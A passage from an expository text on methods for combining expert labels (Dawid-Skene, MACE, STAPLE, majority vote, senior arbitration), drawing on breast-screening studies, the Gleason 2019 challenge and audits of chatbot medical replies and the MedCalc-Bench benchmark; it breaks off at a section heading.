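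The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a local maximum, a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. This is one reason to start from a sensible estimate, such as the majority vote. Walter and Irwig's final estimates were a prevalence of 5.4%, miss rates of 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. The table shows what the starting and final rates imply for each pattern of votes.

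| Who marked thickening | Men | Probability at the starting rates | Probability at the final rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 2% | 6% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 10% | 27% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% | 99% |
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

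The model estimates each man's probability of being positive. If every man above 50% counts as positive, all 1,692 men get the same label as they do from the majority vote. But the probabilities also show that a finding only reader 1 reported is more than four times as likely to be real as one only reader 2 reported, which would help a project that has time to check only some of the disputed films.

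The estimates of the false-alarm rates are much more precise than those of the miss rates. The standard errors are half a percentage point or less for false alarms, but between 11 and 17 points for misses. The miss rates are less certain because they depend on the men who had the condition, and only about 90 of the 1,692 men the readers examined seem to have had it. Projects looking for rare errors in chatbot replies will face the same problem.

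### What later models add

Dawid-Skene treats every item with the same true label as equally difficult. GLAD, a well-known extension, gives each item its own difficulty. For a yes-or-no label, the probability that expert j is right about item i is 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the expert's ability and b is larger for easier items. An expert with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with b = 1, but 62% of the time when b = 0.25. As b approaches zero, every expert's chance of being right approaches 50%. The model therefore does not penalise an expert heavily for errors on items that everyone finds hard. However, it has to estimate one more unknown per item, and a panel of three provides barely enough labels for that.

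MACE assumes that, with probability θ, a person knows the true label and gives it, and otherwise guesses according to personal habit. This model fits a tired physician well if they read half the replies carefully and pass the rest without reading them. For a four-way label, MACE has only four parameters per person, compared with 12 for Dawid-Skene.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) applied MACE and Dawid-Skene to answers from an online game in which some players had admitted to cheating. One such player gave the most common answer almost every time, and MACE estimated that player's probability of knowing the answer at zero. Dawid-Skene handled the player equally well, because if someone gives the same answer whatever the truth is, that answer multiplies the probability of every possible truth by the same factor, which cancels out of the posterior.

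Other models use each item's content as well as the votes. Dawid-Skene starts every reply at the same prevalence, such as 10%. In a model that Paun and colleagues credit to Raykar and colleagues (2010), a classifier predicts a separate starting probability for each item. The expectation step combines this prediction with the votes, and the maximisation step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities. For the fever reply, the same three votes would produce a posterior of 88% if the classifier gave the reply a 30% chance of containing an error, and 26% if it gave a 2% chance.

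Joint training helps most when each item has only one or two votes. However, Paun and colleagues warn that a poor model of the content will bias all the other estimates. Labels made this way are also unsuitable for testing the classifier that helped make them, because the labels partly reflect its predictions.

STAPLE applies the idea to regions of an image, such as a tumour outlined by several experts. It treats each pixel as an item and gives each expert a sensitivity for pixels inside the tumour and a specificity for pixels outside it. EM estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the tumour. The independence assumption is harder to defend here than for whole images, because one misplaced line can mislabel thousands of neighbouring pixels together.

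Bayesian priors make estimates from sparse data less extreme. Suppose a physician has judged only three replies that contain errors and flagged all three. Simple counting gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the model will treat that physician's next "none" as proof that the reply has no errors, whatever everyone else says. A prior works like adding a few imaginary observations. With one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss, the estimate becomes 4 out of 5, or 80%.

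A *hierarchical* model instead learns the prior from the whole panel. It moves each expert's estimated rates towards the group average, most of all for experts with the fewest judgements. This worked well in three of the four datasets that Paun and colleagues used. In the fourth, a few good players gave most of the answers and many poor players gave the rest, so the average described neither group. The hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene matched the reference labels 89% of the time on that dataset, compared with 94% for the ordinary version.

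### Weights earned on known answers

All of these models estimate an expert's reliability from how well the expert's answers fit with everyone else's. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which he developed for estimating uncertain quantities such as the failure rate of a component, instead tests the experts first. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a range of values for each. One score compares how often the true values fall inside the ranges with how often the expert claimed they would, and a second measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight on the real questions is the product of the two scores, and experts whose ranges are badly unreliable get no weight.

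A labelling project can mix in items with known answers and count each expert's errors on them. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, did this with 565 Indian college students who labelled vehicles in traffic-camera images. Paid experts had already labelled five of every 15 images, and the students did not know that any had been labelled before. The researchers used each student's accuracy on the expert-labelled images to set the starting error rates for a version of STAPLE.

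When weights are learned from agreement, an expert who is right while the rest of the panel is wrong gets a lower weight. Testing experts against an answer key avoids this, but only if the key is trustworthy. If a few senior colleagues wrote the key from their own judgement, the weights measure agreement with those colleagues.

The test also has to be long. Suppose the physicians judge 100 replies whose correct labels are known, and 10 of them contain errors. A physician who catches six of the ten has an estimated sensitivity of 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Physician A's specificity, estimated from the 90 sound replies, would have a standard error of about one percentage point, and in the worked example a difference of one point was enough to change the label.

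### Too few experts, too few shared items

With R experts and a yes-or-no label, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns: each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence. The votes can form 2^R patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide 2^R − 1 independent numbers. Walter and Irwig use these counts to show how many experts a project needs.

| Experts | Unknowns | Numbers the data supply |
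|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two experts are too few to estimate error rates from votes alone, because many different sets of error rates would explain their votes equally well. One solution is to assume that one expert's error rates are already known. Another is to use two groups of items with different prevalences, if each expert's error rates are the same in both. With yes/no labels, there are then six unknowns (two error rates per expert and one prevalence per group) and six independent vote proportions to estimate them from, three in each group.

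Three experts provide just enough information to estimate the model, but not enough to check it. Four provide enough to test whether its assumptions fit, though Walter and Irwig warn that this test may have little power and that a poor fit does not show which assumption failed.

These counts assume that every expert judges every item. If each physician labels a separate batch, there is no agreement to learn from, and adding items will not help. Scales with several points need even more data. With five anaesthetists and four grades, Dawid and Skene had 60 error rates to estimate, and Walter and Irwig expected such estimates to be very unstable except in large samples. Dawid and Skene checked how much their estimates changed when they left out some anaesthetists or patients, a check any project can do.

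Even with plenty of data, a model has a second solution that fits equally well, because swapping "error" and "no error" throughout and reversing each expert's error rates to match leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible solution, in which most experts are right more often than wrong. Paun and colleagues identified the correct solution using a small sample of items with known true labels, as few as five per category.

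The shared blind spots described in the previous section do more harm here than in a plain vote, because the model treats agreement as evidence of skill. If two experts make the same mistakes, the model will underestimate their error rates and can overestimate those of an expert who disagrees with them. Walter and Irwig's reader 2 had the highest estimated rates of both misses and false alarms, but they point out that correlated errors between readers 1 and 3 would also explain these estimates. With only three readers, the data cannot show which explanation is right.

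### How a consistent minority comes to look inaccurate

Assuming that the experts share one true answer causes a different problem when their professional views differ. Suppose five physicians judge 200 replies and none makes a slip. All five pass 100 of the replies and flag 40 that contain false statements. The other 60 contain nothing false but send the patient to an emergency department that night. Physicians A, B and C pass these as acceptably cautious, while D and E consider needless visits harmful and flag all 60.

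The majority vote labels 40 replies as errors and 160 as sound. Measured against these labels, A, B and C have perfect scores, while D and E each appear to have raised 60 false alarms on the 160 sound replies, a specificity of 62.5%. The expectation step then reproduces the same labels, because three apparently perfect physicians agree on every reply, and the algorithm stops. Taking D and E's view as the truth gives a lower likelihood, so the result is not just an artifact of the starting point.

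If another physician with D and E's view replaces C, the 60 replies are labelled as errors. A and B then appear to miss 60 errors out of 100, although their judgements have not changed.

D's and E's low scores also affect how the model treats their judgements of other replies. Suppose the next reply contains a dangerous dose, which A, B and C overlook and D and E catch. The model gives D and E's warning little weight because it estimates that they often flag sound replies. Their legitimate dissent about emergency visits has therefore reduced the weight of their correct findings about doses. A vote would also overrule them on this reply, but it would not record them as unreliable.

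The posterior is the probability that one answer is true, so it does not preserve the split either, although it looks like a soft label. It can be close to 100% even when experts are divided. Suppose ten physicians each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and half of all replies contain errors. If six physicians say "error" and four say "none", the posterior probability of an error is 94%. If 60 of 100 such physicians say "error", it is almost exactly 100%. This near-certainty is sensible if the other 40 made mistakes, but if they hold a different view of good practice, it results from assuming that only one answer can be right. The section on keeping disagreement in the labels covers models that predict each expert's own answer, which do not need this assumption.

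Before trusting low scores, a project should check whether the low-scoring experts agree with one another. Two people who make random slips will rarely make the same ones, but D and E agree on every reply. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, had ten anaesthetists judge the fitness of 200 patients. They looked for clusters of anaesthetists who agreed closely, and separately used maximum likelihood on the same data to estimate each patient's "true" category. Experts can also form a cluster because they were trained to make the same mistake, so someone still has to ask them for their reasons.

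### Comparisons with majority vote

If all experts have similar error rates, an annotator model has little to correct, and its labels will usually match the majority vote. It should do best when skill varies widely and each person has judged many items. Paun and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2018 when comparing six models with majority vote on four language datasets. Their results are about crowds, since the labels came from paid online workers and players of an online game.

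Si, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CytoCrowd*, ran a similar comparison with experts. Four pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, separately marked cells on 446 microscope images and assigned each cell to one of 34 categories. A senior pathologist then produced the reference labels. The table gives the share of labels that matched the reference in each study.

| Task | Labellers | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
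|---|---|---|---|
| Which sense a word has | 34 online workers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Which of two events came first | 76 online workers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 online workers | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| How a phrase relates to the text before it | 294 game players | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What category a cell belongs to | 4 pathologists | 0.903 | 0.893 |

Every worker on the word-sense task was more than 95% accurate, so there was nothing to gain from modelling their errors. The largest improvement over majority vote was on the data from the game, whose players included both cheats and experts. When Paun and colleagues gave rare categories the same weight as common ones, the gap on the game data was even wider, with an F1 score of 0.73 for majority vote and 0.87 for Dawid-Skene.

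Even so, the full error tables were too complicated for the smallest dataset. With 34 workers and three word senses, Dawid-Skene has 204 error rates to estimate from 1,770 answers. When Paun and colleagues held back some answers and used each model to predict them, Dawid-Skene did worse on this dataset than a model that gave everyone the same error rates.

In Paun and colleagues' comparisons with reference labels, majority vote tied twice and lost twice, but their results are sometimes cited as evidence that it outperforms models such as Dawid-Skene. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026), which pools labels from 11 language models, cites them this way.

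The pathologists' result is the only one of the five in which voting did best. Si and colleagues suggest that modelling annotators' errors brings no advantage when every annotator is a reliable expert. That is plausible, but too little data could also explain the result. With 34 categories, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 1,122 error rates per pathologist, or 4,488 for all four, from 14,579 labels, about three for each rate. A simpler model such as MACE might have done better with so few labels. Any method would also have had little to combine, because only 11% of the cells had marks from all four pathologists and 35% had a mark from just one.

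The reference labels may also favour the vote, because the senior pathologist made them by reviewing the four pathologists' labels, and it is easy to accept a label that three colleagues have already chosen. Si and colleagues mention possible bias from relying on one expert. The two methods differ by one percentage point, without confidence intervals, so the safest reading is that they performed about equally.

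Sharma and colleagues made one set of vehicle labels by majority vote and another with STAPLE, then trained seven object detectors on each set. The majority-vote labels produced better detectors in six cases and an equally good one in the seventh. Those six scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

This is weak evidence against STAPLE. The students started from boxes that a detector had already drawn around the vehicles and labelled, and they left about 83% of them unchanged, so much of their agreement came from that detector. Majority vote also produced more boxes than STAPLE (316,220 against 283,402). The detectors trained on the majority-vote labels therefore had about 12% more vehicles to learn from, which could explain their advantage.

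There is not yet good evidence that an annotator model produces better labels than a vote for a small panel of similarly skilled experts. The model's estimated error rates and probabilities can still be useful. When Paun and colleagues dropped the items with the least certain labels under each model, accuracy on the rest rose for every model they checked. A project could therefore use these probabilities to choose which items need another opinion.

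### The Gleason 2019 challenge

The choice of method can change what a study concludes even when the resulting labels are similar. Gleason 2019 was a competition for algorithms that grade prostate cancer. Pathologists assign each area of glandular tissue a grade from 1 to 5 according to its pattern, and the score for a whole sample is the sum of its two most common grades. The organisers used STAPLE to combine several pathologists' annotations and scored the algorithms against the result.

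In *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker re-examined the public training data, in which six pathologists had annotated some or all of 244 samples. They first removed 185 of the 1,171 annotations because of obvious drawing mistakes, such as unclosed outlines, which turned graded tissue into background. They then used kappa to measure each pathologist's agreement with the combined labels. They also measured each pathologist's agreement with labels made only from the other pathologists' annotations, because every pathologist had contributed to the combined labels.

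| Pathologist | STAPLE, all annotations | Majority vote, all annotations | STAPLE, others only | Majority vote, others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.431 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.681 |
| 4 | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.539 | 0.591 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.781 | 0.578 | 0.674 |
| 6 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.472 |

STAPLE and majority vote agreed closely (kappa 0.846) but produced different rankings of the pathologists. Pathologist 1 came last under STAPLE and second to last under majority vote. Small differences like this may be noise, particularly because pathologist 2 had only 20 usable annotations.

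Leaving out a pathologist's own annotations made a bigger difference. Pathologist 3 replaced pathologist 5 at the top, and pathologist 6's agreement with STAPLE dropped from 0.666 to 0.463. An algorithm that scored 0.60 against the STAPLE labels would look worse than four of the six pathologists when compared with the first column of figures, but better than five of them when compared with the third. Foucart and colleagues did not rescore the competing algorithms, so nobody knows how much the official ranking would have changed.

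The rule for turning a graded image into one score mattered as much as the method of combining experts. If every pixel counts, each pathologist's average agreement with the others is between 0.24 and 0.38. If the second most common grade counts only when it covers at least half the area of the first, the same annotations give a range of 0.38 to 0.54.

Combining annotations pixel by pixel can also produce a compromise score that no pathologist gave. Under the half-area rule, four pathologists' annotations of one sample gave scores of 6, 6, 8 and 2, while STAPLE and majority vote both gave 4. When STAPLE differed from the voting methods, its score was more likely to be such a compromise.

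Foucart and colleagues also mapped how closely the six pathologists agreed. Pathologists 3, 4 and 5 formed a loose group, and 2 and 6 formed a tighter one, although they had only four usable samples in common. All the combined labels lay nearest to the first group, whose members had annotated most of the samples. Pathologist 1 stood apart from both groups, yet one published study had used only that pathologist's annotations as its ground truth.

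## Sending split cases to a senior expert

A project that trusts one expert more than the rest can reserve that person for the disputed items. In *senior adjudication*, two or more experts first judge every item separately. A rule identifies the items on which they split, and another expert, often a more experienced one, labels those. All other items keep the label the first experts agreed on. Screening services call this arbitration and the additional expert the *arbiter*.

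When two readers answer a yes-or-no question, any disagreement is a split. With five readers, the project must decide whether one dissent is enough to call in the arbiter, and on a five-point scale it might ignore gaps of one point. It can also send the arbiter items on which the readers agree. Some breast-screening centres in England send a woman's images to arbitration whenever one or both readers want to recall her for more tests, while others do so only when the readers disagree.

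### What the arbiter sees

Some arbiters judge *blind*, without seeing the first readers' answers. With two readers and a yes-or-no label, a blind arbiter breaks the tie, so the labels are the same as in a majority vote of all three experts, but the arbiter reads only the disputed items. With more possible answers, a blind arbiter may give one that neither reader gave, so the project must decide beforehand whether that answer stands.

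Other arbiters see the earlier answers and the reasons for them, which helps most when an expert has overlooked something. Suppose one physician flags the fever reply and notes the packet's instruction to leave four to six hours between doses. An arbiter who reads the note can check the packet and settle the matter quickly. A blind arbiter may miss that instruction and outvote the one person who caught the error. But an arbiter may also believe a confident, mistaken note, and a ruling made after seeing the earlier answers is no longer an independent vote.

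### How many errors an arbiter can remove

Suppose two readers are each wrong on 10% of items and err independently. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of items. Exactly one is wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, and these are the splits that go to the arbiter. The errors left in the labels are

errors left = share on which both are wrong + (share of splits × arbiter's error rate on splits)

If the arbiter is wrong on 5% of the splits, 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.05, or 1.9%, of all items end up with the wrong label. The second column of figures below assumes that the readers share some blind spots, so each is still wrong on 10% of items but both are wrong on 5%.

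| | Readers err independently | Readers share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so no review | 1% | 5% |
| Split, so the arbiter decides | 18% | 10% |
| Errors left if the arbiter is wrong on 5% of splits | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Errors left if the arbiter is wrong on 20% of splits | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Errors left if the arbiter tosses a coin | 10% | 10% |

The arbiter's accuracy on disputed items matters a great deal when the readers err independently. An arbiter no better than the first two readers, wrong on 10% of the splits, would leave 2.8% of labels wrong, the same rate Condorcet's formula gives for a majority of three. Disputed items are probably harder than average, so an expert who is right 95% of the time overall may do worse on them.

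When the readers share blind spots, even a perfect arbiter leaves 5% of the labels wrong, because nobody sends the arbiter the items that both readers got wrong. The project team would also see fewer splits, 10% instead of 18%, and might take this as a sign of good labels.

Split rates vary between teams. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), compared two periods at a Scottish centre where two people read every mammogram. An experienced team split on 36 of 4,654 mammograms (0.8%), and a less experienced team split on 92 of 3,738 (2.5%). The experienced readers may well have been more accurate, but we can't tell from the split rate alone.

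The limit is much tighter when readers overlook most errors. If two readers each catch 21% of the errors in chatbot replies and work independently, both miss 62% of them, so even a perfect arbiter who ruled on every split could raise the share caught to only 38%.

### Errors that every first reader passed

Cecil and Freedman wanted adjudicators to see sections that the first readers had wrongly passed, as well as those on which the readers split. They therefore had GPT-5 check each section for factual errors and added what it flagged to the pool for adjudication.

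| Why the section went to adjudicators | Sections |
|---|---|
| First readers split | 402 |
| Only the language model reported an error | 389 |
| The researchers had prompted a chatbot to insert an error, and nobody reported one | 35 |
| Every first reader reported an error, but the model did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

General practitioners and fact-checkers then ruled separately on all 834 sections. Most sections got one ruling from each group. The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections and none in 120. On the other 22, two general practitioners had ruled and they disagreed. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 sections and none in 172, and disagreed with each other on 66.

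If only disagreements between people had gone to adjudicators, 424 of these sections would have kept the label "no error", because every first reader who saw them (just one person for some sections) had passed them. The medical experts must have found errors in at least 282 of the 424 (about two thirds), since the rest of the pool contained only 410 sections.

These overlooked errors are why GPT-5's measured precision rose from 2% against unanimous first-pass labels to 90% against either adjudicated reference. A single first reader found only about a fifth of the errors recorded in those references. But the model was not sufficient by itself, because it passed 173 sections in which the medical experts found an error (a count that averages split rulings).

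Among the first readers, medical professionals found 12% of the errors in the medical experts' reference, students found 22% and AI researchers found 37%. The groups read different sections, so the comparison is rough. The professionals may have missed more because they could rely on what they knew, whereas the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each reply. Arbiters chosen for seniority may also rely on what they know and miss errors unless they are required to check.

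Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health. Medical experts ruled on 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had not, and found errors in 51 of them (78%). They also ruled on 59 sections in which only the original annotators had marked an error, and rejected 27. Some of these differences arose because MedExpert's annotators concentrated on possible harm to patients, while the new experts also counted small inaccuracies as errors.

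### How far the rulings can be trusted

Most labels rest on one adjudicator's ruling, although two adjudicators of the same type often disagreed. Medical experts agreed on 81% of the 114 sections that two of them judged (alpha 0.05), and fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 such sections (alpha about 0.15). If medical experts disagreed at the same rate on the 720 sections that only one of them judged, a second expert would have contradicted about 140 of those labels.

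Nobody knows how well these adjudicators would agree on ordinary sections. They saw only sections where something suggested an error, and they read in the survey that some reviewers had noticed issues with each excerpt. Both probably made them more likely to find errors. The design also left out sections that the readers and the model all passed, apart from the 35 with a planned error, so the reference still lacks the errors that everyone overlooked. This would make the recall figures too high.

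Because the pool came partly from GPT-5's own alarms, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Measured against the medical experts' reference, GPT-5's typical precision was 82% and it found 67% of the errors, while Gemini's typical precision was 83% and it found 59%. These figures could be too low, because some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that no adjudicator saw, but they are still far above the first readers' 21%.

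The comments are a harder problem. Each medical expert first judged a section alone, then read what the first readers or the model had written about it. Experts who had found no error, or had wanted to do more research, then judged the section again. The second question began "Assuming the comments are correct", so experts were not really asked whether they were. Experts first wanted more research in 12% of judgements, and after reading the comments they called all but two of those sections errors. Experts who had first found no error kept that view about two thirds of the time. About a fifth of all judgements became "error" only at this second step.

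Sometimes the comment was clearly useful because it corrected a slip. In one case, a chatbot had listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert passed the section at first, then read the model's objection that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually have this effect. The expert changed the label to a major error and wrote that the first judgement had been wrong.

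The fact-checkers provide a partial check on this influence. They also read the comments, but they had to find their own evidence and nobody asked them to assume the comments were right. The model's precision against their rulings was also 90%, so the wording of the medical experts' question probably does not explain most of that figure. However, the fact-checkers' method had its own bias, because it let them treat missing evidence as a sign of fabrication. One chatbot reply said Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found neither symptom on the websites of major clinics and ruled the statement a fabrication. The medical expert ruled it correct, as a complication that some patients have.

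### Physicians check the labels of MedCalc-Bench

Arbitration can also correct a test set that is already in use. MedCalc-Bench is a public benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as stroke risk. To make the labels, its developers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and wrote scripts to calculate the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1,047 labels in the benchmark's test set.

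In this audit, both first judgements came from machines. One was the original label. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score from the notes five times without seeing the original label, and the researchers generally accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. This produced 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the score as impossible to calculate from the notes. Together these make up 27% of the test set.

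Three physicians among the authors then arbitrated 50 of the largest conflicts, with one physician per case. In most cases, the physician worked out the answer without seeing either label.

| Label | Matched the physician (of 50) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 (20%) | 11–33% |
| Recalculated | 37 (74%) | 60–84% |

The original labels were therefore much worse on the disputed items, but the 20% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the cases for their conflicts. At least three of the physicians' answers matched neither label. If the arbiter had been required to choose one of the two labels, the stored answer in those cases would have been one the physician considered wrong.

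Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. However, nearly all the corrected labels came from Gemini, and physicians' answers replaced only the labels they had reviewed. A model that misreads a scoring rule in the same way as Gemini would get credit for the mistake, so the true gap between the two sets of scores may be smaller.

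The labels also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for answers that matched the original labels and the other for answers that matched recalculated labels. Everything else was the same. On the 50 cases that physicians had judged, the copy trained on recalculated labels averaged 51.9% late in training, and the other averaged 38.4%. This comparison is more convincing than the model scores because the physicians supplied the reference, although 50 cases is a small test.

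No physician in this audit examined the 601 items on which the new and original labels matched, or the 160 on which Gemini's runs did not agree. Ye and colleagues point out that five runs of one model can all misread the same rule. If GPT-4 or the scripts had made the same mistake, the labels would match and the error would stay in the benchmark.

Some of the disputed questions also had several defensible answers. Notes that follow a patient for weeks often don't make clear which day to use when calculating the score. Another question asks for a patient's opioid dose as a morphine equivalent. Older American guidance multiplies a high daily dose of methadone by 12, and current guidance multiplies it by 4.7, so 100 milligrams of methadone becomes either 1,200 or 470 milligrams of morphine. Some American states still appear to follow the older rule. A physician who rules on such a case has to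 pick a guideline, and that choice becomes part of the answer labelled correct.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides stronger evidence because biopsies and later diagnoses show which rulings were right. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) describes an English service where a third reader settled disagreements. Over two screening rounds, 5,635 cases went to arbitration and 1,519 of those women (27%) had further tests. Of the women tested, 128 (8.4%) had cancer, and they accounted for 3.6% of all the cancers the service found. These figures show how often the third reader was right to recall a woman, but not how often the reader was wrong to dismiss one.

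Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could measure both because they used old mammograms from women whose later health they knew. Their analysis covered 45,602 women from two London centres. In one version, the first and second judgements came from the original two readers. In the other, an AI system from Google replaced the second reader. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. Each pair could see the earlier opinions and had to reach a joint decision, so arbitration involved some discussion, unlike a ruling by a single expert.

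The table compares these results with those of a rule that recalls a woman if either reader asks for it. The counts follow from the published percentages. "Cancers" includes those that appeared within 39 months, many of which may not have been visible on the original images.

| First two readers | Outcome | Recall if either asks | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Cancers recalled (of 723) | 403 | 347 |
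| Two people | False alarms (of 44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,600 |
| One person and AI | Cancers recalled (of 723) | 473 | 356 |
| One person and AI | False alarms (of 44,879) | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

With two human readers, arbitration removed about 2,300 false alarms but also dismissed 56 cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as with the voting rules. When one reader was an AI, arbitration dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had found. The AI and the human reader had flagged 32.4% of the *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms between two screening visits, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration.

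Arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of these women. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 cases, which gave the arbiters good reason to doubt it, and only the right place in 24. The arbiters could tell which opinion came from the AI, and many thought it unreliable on calcium deposits and on women with earlier mammograms, which it could not use. Such doubts were often justified, and the arbiters overruled the AI 74% of the time when it had wrongly flagged a woman without cancer.

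The study also gives a rough test of reproducibility. The original screening caught 352 of the cancers, so it must have recalled all of those women. When new arbiters ruled on the same two human readers' opinions, about 26 of the women were not recalled. The new arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's care, which may have changed how they judged.

Some screening services don't use an arbiter. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader could recall a woman without the first reader's agreement. Among 99,013 women, the second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms. An arbiter could have prevented many of the false alarms, but might also have dismissed some of the 82 cancers.

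The rule that selects cases for arbitration affects how the first readers behave. In Warren and colleagues' study, one centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall. Before arbitration, the specificity of two human readers was 93.6% at the first centre and 88.8% at the second, where readers knew that someone would check each recall. After arbitration, it was 96.4% at the first and 96.6% at the second. A project that judges its first readers' labels should therefore consider what those readers expected to happen to a case after they labelled it.

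Some splits also disappear when the second reader can see the first reader's answer. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women screened in England. All 43 centres arbitrated disagreements, but only some hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

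If seeing the first reader's decision caused the whole gap, second readers copied about 2,200 recalls that would otherwise have gone to arbitration. Of the women finally recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the decision was hidden and 20.6% where it was visible. Cooper and colleagues warn that the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see their decisions, which copying cannot directly explain. Still, keeping the first judgements independent takes little effort and ensures that the arbiter sees the real disagreements.

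Both centres in Warren and colleagues' study sent a woman to arbitration only if at least one reader wanted to recall her. Neither reader had wanted to recall 115 of the 136 women with interval cancers, so arbitration could not have helped those women. Some of their cancers had probably not yet formed or were too small to see. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system selected 1,345 cases for additional arbitration. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 additional cancers. A project can similarly check some of the items on which everyone agreed, as the section on chaining methods explains.

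### One expert's threshold becomes the label

Later evidence can show that an arbiter in cancer screening was wrong, because the patient either has cancer or does not. Many judgements about chatbot replies cannot be checked this way, so the arbiter's idea of what counts as an error becomes part of the reference standard.

Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators had to rate how serious each error was. In about 44% of their judgements, the medical experts found an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding, and in another 40% they found one they considered too minor to matter. The final label counted both as errors. If an arbiter had counted only errors that could affect the patient, the share of judgements that found an error would have fallen from about 84% to 44%.

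The effect is strongest when one senior expert settles every split. Suppose, as before, that a third of physicians think it is wrong for a chatbot to send the feverish child to an emergency department that night. Two randomly chosen readers will both flag such a reply 11% of the time and split 44% of the time. If the arbiter shares the minority view, 56% of these replies will be labelled as errors, compared with 11% if the arbiter does not. Choosing a different arbiter at random for each reply gives 26%, the same as a vote of three, but similar replies then get different labels depending on who settled the split. A single arbiter is more consistent, but a model trained on the labels will learn that person's view of emergency visits.

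Having a second arbiter rule separately, even on a sample of the splits, shows how many labels depend on who the arbiter is. Cecil and Freedman could measure agreement between adjudicators only because they obtained second rulings on some sections. When two adjudicators of the same type disagreed, Cecil and Freedman left the section out of the reference for that type but kept both rulings in the published data. This avoids scoring a model on an unsettled question, but it also makes a contested section more likely to stay in the reference if only one person judged it.

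Written reasons can reveal a disagreement that matching labels hide. One chatbot reply told the parent of a 14-year-old with cystic fibrosis that patients typically need 200–300% of the usual calories, and described ordinary nutrition products as made for the disease. The fact-checker and the medical expert both recorded a major error. The fact-checker objected to the calorie figure, citing a hospital's advice that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than others. The medical expert wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake, and that rural families sometimes have to make do with a less preferred product. Someone correcting the reply from the labels alone would not know that the experts disagreed about the calorie figure.

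The first readers' reasons are also worth keeping. Even after an arbiter overrules a reader, a note such as "wrong dosing interval" points to a possible error that someone can still check.

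## Discussing split cases until the panel agrees

In a *panel discussion*, the experts who disagreed about an item settle the split themselves instead of leaving it to an arbiter. They tell one another what they saw and why they judged it as they did, then judge the item again. Many papers call this "adjudication", but others use that word for a senior expert's ruling, so readers have to check which procedure produced a set of labels.

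### Rounds, a stopping rule and a fallback vote

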